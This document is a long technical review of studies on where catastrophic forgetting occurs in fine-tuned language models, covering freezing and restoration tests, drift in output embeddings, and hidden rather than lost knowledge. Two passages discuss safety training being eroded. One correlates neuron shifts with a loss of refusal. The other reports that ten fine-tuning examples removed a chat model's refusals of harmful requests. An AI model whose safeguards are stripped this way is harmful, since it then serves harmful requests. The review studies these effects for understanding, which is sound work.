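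| Measure | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3.5 Mini | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Growth on mathematics only | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests only | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

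The safety-critical neurons have the highest average correlation, and the contrast with random neurons is large in Qwen3 and Mistral. In OLMo 2, the correlation for random neurons is almost as high, and the correlation for KL divergence is higher. With eight points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so two of the four models are borderline and Phi-3.5 is far below the threshold. This threshold is too low, because it assumes independent observations, and successive checkpoints of one run are not independent.

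Growth on mathematics alone has a higher correlation than the combined measure in OLMo 2 and Mistral. Shrinkage on harmful requests, which ought to be a more direct sign that refusal is weakening, has an average correlation of only 0.08. When Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with logic puzzles, the combined measure averaged 0.58 and growth on the new task alone 0.56. Much of the combined measure's predictive power may therefore come from how far the model has learned the new task. Misalignment and mathematical activity both tend to rise during training, and two quantities that rise over the same eight checkpoints will correlate even if neither affects the other.

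A comparison between training sets avoids this problem. Yan and colleagues prepared two versions of the worked solutions, one edited to take mental shortcuts, such as accepting a first guess without checking it, and one edited to avoid them. The shortcut version produced a higher reciprocal activation shift in all four models. It also raised misalignment by an average of 12.85 points, whereas the careful version lowered it by 2.94. But in OLMo 2, despite the larger shift, the shortcut version raised misalignment by 0.29 points, compared with 1.00 for the careful version.

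If the correlations hold up in more models, a developer could use the measure as a warning sign during training, whether or not changes in the neurons cause the loss of refusal. Silencing the neurons in the original model shows only that refusal depends on them, not that changes in them cause this loss. Yan and colleagues suggest constraining updates to the safety-critical neurons during training, but leave the experiment to future work.

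## Testing a location by freezing it or restoring it

A neuron can change a lot during fine-tuning, or be very important, without causing any forgetting. Testing whether a change did harm requires preventing it by freezing the parameters, or undoing it by restoring their old values, and then measuring the loss on the old task again. Much of the work on where forgetting happens omits this test, and its conclusions conflict.

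### Conflicting reports of the site

According to *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026), earlier studies place forgetting in early attention layers, the lower layers as a whole, or the MLPs. The paper attributes this disagreement mainly to correlational measures, such as how far the weights moved. *Model-Dowser* (2026) reports that models handling both images and text forget severely once fine-tuning extends to the deeper layers of the language model, which makes those layers another candidate. But fine-tuning deeper layers may also mean training more parameters, so depth may not be the cause.

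The account of forgetting in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Imanov, 2026) changed between versions. In the January version, Imanov described models with 109 to 400 billion parameters and found attention heads in the lower layers most susceptible. The June version, by Lundstrom-Imanov, covers twenty models, ten of them closed, and adds MLPs in the middle and deep layers to the account. The models and scope differ so much that neither version is good evidence that a particular location is responsible for forgetting.

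Gu and Feng (2020), in *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, used both interventions and correlations. They trained translation models on general text, mostly news, and then on a special domain such as law or biomedicine. In separate runs, they froze each module alone and froze everything except that module. Freezing any one module made little difference, except that freezing the output layer reduced forgetting without harming performance on the new domain. Training only the MLPs let the model adapt well but also made it forget. So changes to the MLPs were enough to cause forgetting, but freezing the MLPs did not prevent it, presumably because other modules then adapted instead and caused forgetting themselves.

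Gu and Feng's claim about single parameters rests on weaker evidence. They scored importance by multiplying activation by gradient, found that the most important parameters had changed the most, and concluded that this excessive change causes forgetting. But a parameter that strongly affects translation in general may receive larger gradients from any text. They suggested freezing the important parameters but left the experiment to future work.

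A more recent study has the same gap. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on given answers. They looked for the circuit, the set of attention heads a task depends on, in Qwen2.5 3B before and after training on science questions. To find it, they replaced heads' activations with those from a different question and searched for a small set of heads whose replacement changed the answer. The circuit had 297 heads before training. It had about 265 after supervised fine-tuning, including 52 percent of the original heads, and about 296 after reinforcement learning, including 68 percent.

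Much of this overlap would be expected by chance. The model has 576 heads, so 265 heads picked at random would include about 46 percent of the original circuit, and 296 would include about 51 percent. The supervised model's overlap is only 6 points above chance, which could mean that training rebuilt the circuit or that the search does not reliably find the same heads. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also searched for circuits with chemistry questions, which resemble the new data, but measured forgetting on other abilities, such as common sense and coding. As they describe the method, the reinforcement learning run started from the supervised model, so it had two stages of training while the supervised model had one. They found almost no correlation between how necessary a head was and how its place in the circuit changed (−0.13 and 0.02). They didn't freeze or restore the lost heads, so the study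 cannot show that losing them caused the forgetting.

### What the two tests measure

In a freezing test, one repeats the fine-tuning with a group of parameters held at their old values. Han and colleagues call the fraction of forgetting this prevents the group's causal share:

$$\text{causal share} = 1 - \frac{F_{\text{frozen}}}{F},$$

where $F$ is the rise in old loss after ordinary fine-tuning and $F_{\text{frozen}}$ the rise when the group stays fixed. If the old loss rises by 0.50 nats in the ordinary run and by 0.35 with the group frozen, the share is 30 percent. A negative share means that freezing made the forgetting worse.

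A restoration test takes the finished model, resets the group to its values from before fine-tuning, leaves every other parameter unchanged, and measures the old loss without further training. The formula for the fraction recovered is the same, with the restored model in place of the frozen one.

In a freezing test, the other parameters adjust to the frozen group during training and may reach quite different values than they would in ordinary fine-tuning, so the result shows whether the forgetting would have happened without the group's changes. In a restoration test, the other parameters have already adapted to those changes, and the result shows whether the finished model would do better without them. Restoration also takes much less compute, because freezing needs a new training run for every group.

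Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used restoration on image classifiers that had learned five kinds of object and then five others. Resetting the highest layers to their values from before the second task recovered much more of the first ability than resetting the lowest layers did. They also froze the lowest layers during the second task. The network still learned the task well, so those layers did not need to change for the new learning, but this experiment doesn't measure how much forgetting the freeze prevented.

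Causal shares from separate tests need not add up to 100 percent. Suppose the medical model forgets anatomy only if both its attention and its MLPs change. Freezing either one prevents all the forgetting, so the shares add up to 200 percent. If instead either part can learn the drug facts alone and cause the same forgetting, freezing one moves the learning and the forgetting to the other, so both shares are zero. Gu and Feng's results with single modules look more like the second case.

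Freezing can also prevent forgetting by preventing learning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of familiar and new facts, then tested it on other facts that were familiar before the training. When every parameter could change, the model learned 94.6 percent of the new facts and answered 78.0 percent of the test questions correctly. When only attention could change, it answered 93.1 percent of the test questions correctly but learned just 1.0 percent of the new facts. A model trained only on familiar facts scored 95.8 percent on the test, so restricting training to attention avoided about 85 percent of the loss. This doesn't show that changes to the frozen parameters caused the forgetting, because learning almost no new facts could itself explain why the model forgot less. The restriction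 can still be useful to someone who wants a model to learn a new style of answering but no new facts.

The number of frozen parameters matters too. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that as more of BERT, an older language model, was frozen, forgetting fell sharply only once about 95 percent of the parameters were frozen. Each step changed both which layers could learn and how many parameters could, and the researchers decline to attribute the drop to a single causal mechanism.

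### Freezing the embeddings of unused tokens

Han and colleagues designed their freezing tests with these problems in mind. They trained six small models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured the rise in loss on English and computer code. They divided each model into input embeddings, output embeddings and the body, which is everything else. They split each part into three bands by the typical size of a parameter's gradient on the Korean text, as recorded by Adam's running average $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and froze one band at a time. To control for the number of parameters frozen, they also froze an equal number of body parameters, starting with those with the smallest gradients.

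The table gives the causal shares of the output embeddings with the smallest gradients (below $10^{-6}$) and of the equal-sized control, along with the largest causal share of any body band.

| Model | Output embeddings, lowest band | Equal number in the body | Largest body band | New learning lost by freezing that band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 31.4% | 11.2% | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.7% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 23.8% |
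| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.0% | 2.9% | 57.0% | 13.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 31.3% | 4.4% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.0% | 12.3% | 26.8% | 36.3% |

Freezing the output embeddings did not reduce new learning in any of the five models, so forgetting didn't fall just because the models learned less Korean. The control also rules out the number of frozen parameters as the explanation, although it covers only the body parameters with the smallest gradients. But the table doesn't support the claim that forgetting "concentrates" in the output embeddings, because a band in the body has a larger share in four of the five models. In Pythia 410M, however, that band has about 271 million parameters, against 39 million in the output group, so the output embeddings still account for more forgetting per parameter.

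Unlike other parts of the network, the output embeddings can be frozen without reducing new learning. Han and colleagues conclude that learning and forgetting occur in separate regions of the network, but OLMo 2 is an exception. Freezing one band of its body, about 93 million parameters, prevented 25.5 percent of the forgetting and reduced new learning by only 1.0 percent.

The shares in this experiment also do not add up to 100 percent, even though the nine groups contain nearly all of a model's parameters. They total 123 percent in TinyLlama and 70 percent in Pythia 410M.

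The sixth model, Pythia 160M, did not fit the pattern at the best learning rate for Korean. Its old loss rose by more than 3 nats, and freezing the low-gradient output embeddings made the forgetting slightly worse. At one-thirtieth of that rate, the same group's share was 68.8 percent. So a location found at one learning rate may not hold at another.

### How a tiny gradient becomes a full-sized step

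The output embeddings with the smallest gradients belong mostly to tokens that rarely or never occur in the Korean text, such as many English word pieces. These embeddings drift.

1. The model computes a raw score for each token $t$ by multiplying its final vector $h$ by the token's output embedding $w_t$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_t$ that add up to 1.
2. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient of the loss for each embedding is
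$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h,$$
where the bracket $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other. Training therefore pulls the correct token's embedding towards $h$ and pushes all the others away.
3. A token that never occurs in the new data is never correct, so training only pushes it away. Each push is tiny, because the model already gives the token a very low probability. But the vectors $h$ have a good deal in common across the Korean text, so the pushes point in similar directions.
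4. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size. A small gradient that keeps the same sign therefore produces nearly as large a step as a big one.
5. After many steps, the embedding has moved far enough to lower the token's score in English text too, where it is often the right answer. The old loss rises.

For a gradient that stays at a constant value $g$, Adam's step has the size

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}.$$

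The usual value of $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. A typical output parameter in these models has a gradient of around $5\times10^{-8}$, which gives a step of 0.83η. A typical body parameter has a gradient of around $10^{-5}$, which gives a step of 0.999η. The output parameter's gradient is therefore 200 times smaller, but its step is only 17 percent smaller. The plain gradient product multiplies by the tiny new-data gradient, so it would give the output parameter a score close to zero. The version corrected for Adam uses the actual step, so it would give a much larger score.

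Input embeddings do not drift in this way because training changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. In the models with separate input and output embeddings, between 35 and 51 percent of the input parameters never received a gradient, while every output parameter did. Freezing the low-gradient input embeddings changed forgetting by less than 2 percent.

Han and colleagues also measured how far parameters moved over 120 steps in Pythia 410M. Those with the smallest gradients moved 72 percent as far as those with the largest, and much more consistently in one direction. This fits the explanation, but Han and colleagues pooled parameters from the whole model, so the result cannot show that the output embeddings behaved this way.

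If unused tokens cause the damage, forgetting should be worse when the new data leave out more of the old vocabulary. For each new dataset, Han and colleagues measured the share of positions in the old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. With Pythia's tokenizer, the share was 33.9 percent for mathematics, 55.9 percent for code and 63.2 percent for Korean. Forgetting in Pythia 410M rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657 nats, and the ranking was the same in two other models. The jump for Korean is partly due to a higher learning rate, which Han and colleagues estimate made forgetting about four times worse. Across ten combinations of model and data, the rank correlation was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 they had set in advance. The share can therefore roughly rank datasets by risk for a given model, but it predicts the amount of forgetting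 poorly.

### Slowing the drift

A possible remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ in the formula for Adam's step. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the step for a gradient of $5\times10^{-8}$ shrinks from 0.83η to 0.0005η, so the embedding barely moves. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to this value for the output layer only. A common token's output embedding has larger gradients, so it keeps much more of its step.

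The experiment covered eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the seven that trained stably, raising $\epsilon$ prevented 39.4 to 67.9 percent of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as with ordinary training. The change also helped preserve test scores in a separate experiment with mathematical text. Pythia 6.9B lost an average of 3.21 points on five standard tests after ordinary training, but 0.52 points with a raised $\epsilon$.

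Two other interventions on the same embeddings gave similar results. One froze the embeddings of tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data, and the other updated an embedding only when its token appeared in the current batch. In five models, the three methods differed by at most 5.7 percentage points. Since they work in different ways, the benefit probably comes from holding those embeddings in place rather than from a side effect of changing the optimizer.

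Random controls give a more complicated picture. In Qwen2.5, with 1 percent of the training text drawn from old data, Han and colleagues froze 96.6 percent of the output embeddings:

| Embeddings frozen | Forgetting prevented | Change in new learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest tokens in the new data | 68.2% | −0.2% |
| Random tokens | 66.4% | −4.4% |

The random set prevented almost as much forgetting, but this is weak evidence against the location because a random set that large also contains about 96.6 percent of the rare tokens. Freezing it reduces learning more because it also contains most of the common Korean tokens, whose embeddings need to change. In another experiment, Han and colleagues froze a random 56 percent of the embeddings, which prevented only 12.1 percent of the forgetting and lost 4.5 percent of the learning. Freezing the output parameters with the smallest gradients prevented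 42.7 percent of the forgetting and lost none of the learning. That set was about 40 percent larger than the random one, so the comparison favors it somewhat. Still, random controls are most informative when the frozen set is small enough to leave out many of the suspected units.

The results also depend on the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and other random aspects of a run. In Pythia 410M, the reduction from raising $\epsilon$ ranged from 4.6 to 46.6 percent across six seeds. The runs with the smallest reductions also learned the least Korean, so the larger reductions did not come at the expense of learning. The main results give an average of 43.8 percent for this model from three seeds, but the average over six is 32.7 percent, which is below the headline range. Most of the freezing tests used only two seeds per group, so small differences between causal shares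 are unreliable.

### When the data change, the location changes

Han and colleagues next trained models to follow instructions, using the English dataset Alpaca and its Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca. The two datasets have the same format, but only KoAlpaca introduces much new vocabulary. The table shows how much forgetting was prevented, with the change in new learning in brackets.

| Model and language of the instructions | Freeze MLPs | Freeze attention | Freeze all output embeddings | Raise $\epsilon$ on output layer |
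|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, English | 27.9% (−5.8%) | 16.0% (−1.0%) | 2.7% (−1.2%) | 14.6% (−0.1%) |
| Pythia 410M, Korean | 8.2% (−23.1%) | 42.7% (−0.7%) | −3.7% (+3.0%) | 29.8% (+6.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B, English | 39.7% (−3.7%) | 7.0% (−0.5%) | 0.3% (+0.1%) | 5.6% (−0.3%) |
| Pythia 1.4B, Korean | 47.8% (−16.3%) | 30.2% (+0.4%) | −1.6% (+0.5%) | 33.1% (+0.9%) |

With English instructions, the MLPs account for the largest share of the forgetting and the output embeddings for almost none. With Korean instructions, the output layer matters much more, at least when measured by raising $\epsilon$. Only the 410M model was trained at the same learning rate on both datasets, so it gives the cleaner comparison. A developer who found the damage in the output embeddings while teaching a model Korean would have little reason to look there after fine-tuning it on English medical facts.

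The attention results are harder to fit into this account. On Korean instructions, freezing attention prevented more forgetting than raising $\epsilon$ in the smaller model and almost as much in the larger one, with hardly any loss of learning. Han and colleagues caution that they did not compare attention with an equal number of other parameters, and that freezing attention also changes the vectors that reach the output layer, which may reduce the damage there. They leave open whether attention itself causes some of the forgetting. Freezing attention and raising $\epsilon$ in the same run could help settle this. If the two together prevented no more forgetting than either alone, they would probably be blocking the same damage.

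In the table, freezing all the output embeddings had almost no effect on forgetting with Korean instructions, yet slowing only those with small gradients prevented about 30 percent of it. Han and colleagues explain this by compensation, in which changes to the embeddings of common tokens partly repair the damage, so freezing all the embeddings blocks the repair along with the drift. If they are right, the output layer as a whole has a causal share near zero even though some of its embeddings have a large one, just as a neuron's driving and resisting weights can cancel in its total score. But their direct evidence of compensation comes from the embeddings of unused tokens, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

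### Repair after training

Han and colleagues found that restoring drifted embeddings after training made forgetting worse, even though the drift was its suspected cause. In their Qwen2.5 experiment with 1 percent old data, resetting the embeddings of all the unused tokens to their old values increased forgetting by 12.3 percent after 6.7 million tokens of training and by 68.7 percent after 40 million. Raising $\epsilon$ from the start of the same training had prevented 72.1 percent of the forgetting.

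They also tried a more selective repair on three models trained without old data. The unused tokens had moved largely together, with 66 to 81 percent of their squared displacement along a single direction. Subtracting part of this shared movement recovered at most 4.6 percent of the forgetting. Subtracting all of it left forgetting roughly unchanged but reduced the models' gains in Korean. In OLMo 2, it left the model worse at Korean than before fine-tuning.

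When Han and colleagues kept the shared movement of the embeddings and removed the smaller remainder, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, while new learning fell by less than 2 percent. They therefore interpret the remainder as compensation that protects the old abilities as the shared movement pulls the embeddings away. Both are changes to the same weights, so resetting an embedding removes the remainder along with the shared movement.

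The experiment shows that the finished model depends on these smaller changes for its old abilities. It is less clear how these changes arose. In the runs without old data, training did not reward good predictions on English text, so any protection must have been a by-product of learning Korean. Han and colleagues also looked for compensation in the body of the network, but the result fell short of their preset threshold.

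Moving every parameter in Qwen2.5 part of the way back to its old value was a cruder repair, but it worked better. It recovered 11.4 percent of the forgetting with a 1.0 percent loss of new learning, and 81.0 percent with a 29.9 percent loss. Similarly, Yu and Ananiadou found that scaling down all the changes from vision training equally recovered most of the lost language ability. Uniform scaling shrinks the damage and the compensation together, so neither is left without the other.

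Selective repair sometimes works. Ramasesh and colleagues recovered much of an image classifier's ability on its first task by resetting its highest layers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied a small model trained on synthetic biographies. They traced the harmful change mostly to attention weights and brought old facts back by removing one direction from each weight update. A failed reset of the output embeddings therefore doesn't mean that the old knowledge is gone.

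### Two meanings of "responsible"

Preventing the drift in the unused tokens avoided much of the forgetting, but reversing it after fine-tuning did not improve the model. Both results can be correct because calling the drift "responsible" can mean either that much of the forgetting depended on it or that removing it would improve the finished model, and only the first is true here. Similarly, if a door frame warps and a carpenter planes the door to fit, straightening the frame afterwards leaves a door that no longer fits.

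Which sense matters depends on the goal. A hospital that still has the original model and the drug facts can retrain, so it needs to know which changes to prevent. If it has only the old and new weights and cannot afford another run, it needs to know which changes it can safely undo. In that case, the causal shares from freezing tests may mislead it.

Neither test directly checks a path attribution score, which depends on the whole training route. A parameter can do harm early and become useful later, once others have adapted to it. Its total score may then be positive even though restoring it would raise the old loss, as happened with the second parameter of the two-parameter loss when it moved first. A failed restoration therefore doesn't refute a positive score. A successful freezing test doesn't confirm the score either, because freezing the parameter changes the route the score was computed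 on. Han and colleagues did not compute path scores, so it is unknown whether they would have identified the same embeddings that way as they did by freezing.

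## When the old knowledge is hidden and not lost

A model can fail a question because its weights no longer store the answer, or because they still store it but another answer now scores higher. Suppose the hospital's model gives the right anatomical term a raw score of 8 and the best drug name a score of 3. Fine-tuning on the drug facts then adds 6 to the score of every drug name, whatever the question. The model now answers anatomy questions with drug names, because the best drug name scores 9 and the right term still scores 8. An importance score would identify the weights that produce the 8, because the right answer depends on them, but restoring those weights would achieve nothing, since fine-tuning did not change them. A forgetting score would identify the weights that add the 6.

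### Recovering facts without teaching them again

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, named this kind of failure spurious forgetting and built a test for it. They trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as birthday and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about these people, and afterwards about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

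Zheng and colleagues tested whether the facts had survived by taking checkpoints from the run, training each for one pass on half of the old questions, and testing it on the other half. The two halves share no facts, so a model that had lost the facts in the test half would have scored close to zero. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and the one from the end of the run scored 96 percent. The loss was mostly in the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task, which they call task alignment.

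The example from safety training is less conclusive. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 percent to zero, and fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99 percent. But refusing is one general response, which a model might learn afresh from ten examples, whereas it could not learn the birthdays of thousands of people from the birthdays of others.

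The biography experiment also shows how poorly importance scores can perform when old knowledge is inaccessible rather than lost. Elastic weight consolidation, which relies on such scores, raised final accuracy on the old questions only from 11.2 to 13.5 percent. Freezing the input embeddings and the bottom seven layers, and stopping once the model had learned the new facts, raised it to 44.2 percent. By the measure used for freezing tests, that prevented about 37 percent of the forgetting. Mixing in a fifth of the old data raised accuracy to 76.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the bottom layers are crucial to task alignment, but their freezing result leaves most of the forgetting unexplained.

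### Old functions and new ones

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, reached a similar conclusion about whole tasks. A function vector is a summary of what a model does internally when it performs a task. They compute it in three steps:

1. Show the model several worked examples of a task followed by a question, and record the average output of each attention head at the last token.
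2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model usually fails. Replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Take the ten heads with the largest effects and add up their average outputs.

If $\theta$ stands for the function that the model applies to an input $x$, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid \theta, x)\,P(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta.$$

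Fine-tuning can damage how the model carries out a function, or it can change which function an input activates. Jiang and colleagues argue that the damage is mainly of the second kind, and that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

Researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of language tasks, then intervened on Llama 2 7B while it answered questions from tests it had not been trained on. Adding the original function vector for Hellaswag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, raised the score by 7.3 points on average. In another sequence, subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised the Hellaswag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The original model scored 57.9 in the paper's main results, so the subtraction recovered about half of the loss.

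The subtraction is the better evidence. Adding a function vector can also improve a model that has forgotten nothing, as Jiang and colleagues found on some tasks, so a gain from adding one may not mean the model has recovered anything. They also tried each intervention at five layers and reported the best, which makes both results look stronger. After one sequence of classification tasks, the Hellaswag score fell from 59.0 to 24.2 with five worked examples in the prompt, but only from 57.9 to 47.4 without any. The larger drop with examples is a further difficulty, because examples should help a model select the right function. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the examples now activate the new task's function, but the scores would be the same if the model had become worse at using examples in general.

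Two of their observations matter for attribution. First, the set of attention heads that carry a task shifts during fine-tuning, just as the importance of individual parameters does. Second, some losses reversed without any repair. In one sequence, Llama 2's score on counting objects fell to 67 percent of its original value, then rose to 122 percent of that value two tasks later.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

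Palit and colleagues tried to explain such reversals using biographies whose overlap they could control. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute, such as all the cities, in half. The answers for one population of 2,000 people, A, came from the first half, and those for another, B, came from the second. A small transformer learned both populations perfectly. Palit and colleagues then trained it on 500 new people without showing it the old ones again.

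When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model forgot A and B slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's half, recall of A fell sharply, partly recovered, and then gradually declined. In a version with MLPs, recall of A fell to 53 percent by step 30, rose to 93 percent, and later declined to 75 percent. In an attention-only version, it fell to 12 percent, but the right answer still ranked first among the answers of A's half for 86 percent of A's facts. The model had largely kept the order of A's answers, but answers from B's half now outscored them, as the drug names did in the hospital's model.

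A much smaller model reproduces the three phases. It represents each question by a vector, or key,

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is random and specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the common part. One matrix turns the key into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. A normalization step scales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into a score for every answer.

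Learning a new fact $b$ changes $W_1$ along that fact's key. The change therefore moves the hidden state of an old fact $a$ too, in proportion to the overlap of the two keys. If $\delta_b$ is the slope of the loss on fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state, and there are $n$ new facts, then

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac1n \sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

The approximation holds because the specific parts of the keys are nearly at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. The average slope $\bar\delta$ is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together, in a direction that favors the half of the answers that the new facts use. This shift happens quickly because, in the simulations with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 new facts, the part the new facts share enters every hidden state with weight 0.5, while the part specific to one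 fact enters that fact's hidden state with weight 1/128.

The collapse and recovery occur only when the keys share a common part, the new answers are concentrated in one half, and normalization is present. If the common part is weaker or the new answers come from both halves, forgetting is only gradual. Without normalization, the old facts collapse and never return.

### Why normalization withdraws the shift

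Let $s$ be the size of the common shift and $\sigma$ the size of the part of a hidden state that is particular to one fact. Normalization fixes the total length, so a larger shift leaves less room for the particular part. If $\sigma = 1$ and $s$ grows from 0 to 3, the particular part shrinks from the whole of the normalized vector to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32 percent of its length. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the shift:

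$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}}\right)}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a hidden state. The margin $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favors the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the particular parts.

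At first $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive, because moving towards the right half of the answers helps with every new fact. Once the predictions are in that half, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ drops to nearly zero and the outcome depends on $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$. Early on, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative because the parts specific to each new fact favor wrong answers. Shrinking those parts lowers the loss, so the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive. The shift now obscures correct information, so training on the new facts reduces the shift. The old hidden states share this shift, so the old facts become readable again.

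Recovery is incomplete for two reasons. The force that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, and the output matrix keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Each old hidden state also drifts differently, depending on which new keys resemble its own. This drift, which nothing in the equations reverses, causes the erosion. When the small model gets an old fact wrong, it gives the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

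In the transformers, subtracting the change in answer scores that A's facts had in common removed the collapse. In those with MLPs, this raised recall at the lowest point from 53 to 99 percent. Keeping only the common change produced a shallower collapse than the real one. The common change brings the correct answers to old facts close to being outscored, and the changes specific to each fact cause many of them to be outscored. The two therefore interact, much like the two parameters whose joint effect could not be divided between them in a unique way.

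### Where the transformer writes the shift

To locate the shift, Palit and colleagues took the attention-only model at the end of the collapse, restored one group of weights at a time to its old values, and measured how much of the common shift in the final hidden states disappeared. Restoring the value and output matrices of attention removed 84 percent of it. Restoring the query and key matrices removed 11 percent, the input embeddings 2 percent, normalization 1 percent, and the output embeddings none. In the version with MLPs, restoring the MLPs removed 46 percent and restoring the value and output matrices removed 47 percent. The shift's location therefore depends on the architecture. Palit and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network writes the shift wherever it stores associations.

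These figures are shares of the shift in the hidden states, not of the lost accuracy, and the two can differ widely. Another edit to the attention-only model removed only about a quarter of the shift but raised recall from 12 to 57 percent, which is half of what the model had lost. The output embeddings' share is zero by construction, because the model applies them after the point where the shift is measured, so they may still contribute to the forgetting. In the small associative model, freezing the output matrix during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56 to 61 percent. The zero is therefore no evidence against Han and colleagues' finding that drifting output embeddings cause forgetting in larger models.

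### The same collapse in a pretrained model

For a more realistic test, Palit and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B and a set of 422 facts. The model gave the correct answer for 87 percent of them under the test conditions. In separate runs, they trained it on facts about invented people, whose names give no clue to the answers, and on facts about real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

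Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93 percent, because the training documents made the model more likely to give an answer. It then fell in both runs. It recovered somewhat for invented people as the model learned the new facts, but kept falling for real products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the hints that products give, such as a car model's name suggesting its carmaker. On their account, the shared direction then continues to help with the new facts, so training never undoes the shift. However, they tested only this one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

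They then removed the direction with the largest singular value from the update to each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's layers. This direction accounted for about 15 percent of the squared size of a typical update.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | After removal | New facts recalled | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
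| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing, so the choice of direction matters. But the edit also removed much of the new learning, and stopping the training earlier would have preserved some old facts too. When the ordinary run on products had reached 66 percent on the new facts, it still recalled 72 percent of the old ones. Stopping early would therefore have gained about 17 of the 24 points that the edit gained at step 400. The other 7 came from the edit itself, a modest gain that shows the edit does more than undo some of the training.

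### A fast change in behavior and a slow one in representations

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long hidden knowledge lasts. They used an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols by any of six interchangeable rules. Four levels of expansion give sequences of 16 tokens. After a small transformer had learned the grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol, so the new data was less varied and contained nothing new to learn.

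The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from one half to almost zero. To test what the model still retained, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted rule in its input with a deleted one of the same meaning. The swap hardly changed the hidden state used for the next prediction, and this remained true for orders of magnitude more training steps. After that, the model began to represent the two rules differently, and its predictions after deleted rules got worse at the same time.

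The learning rate $\eta$ affects the two changes differently. Adam moves each parameter by roughly $\eta$ per step. If the steps keep the same sign, the parameter travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the signs are random, it travels only about $\eta\sqrt t$. Covering a distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \quad\text{with a steady gradient,}\qquad t \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2 \quad\text{with noise.}$$

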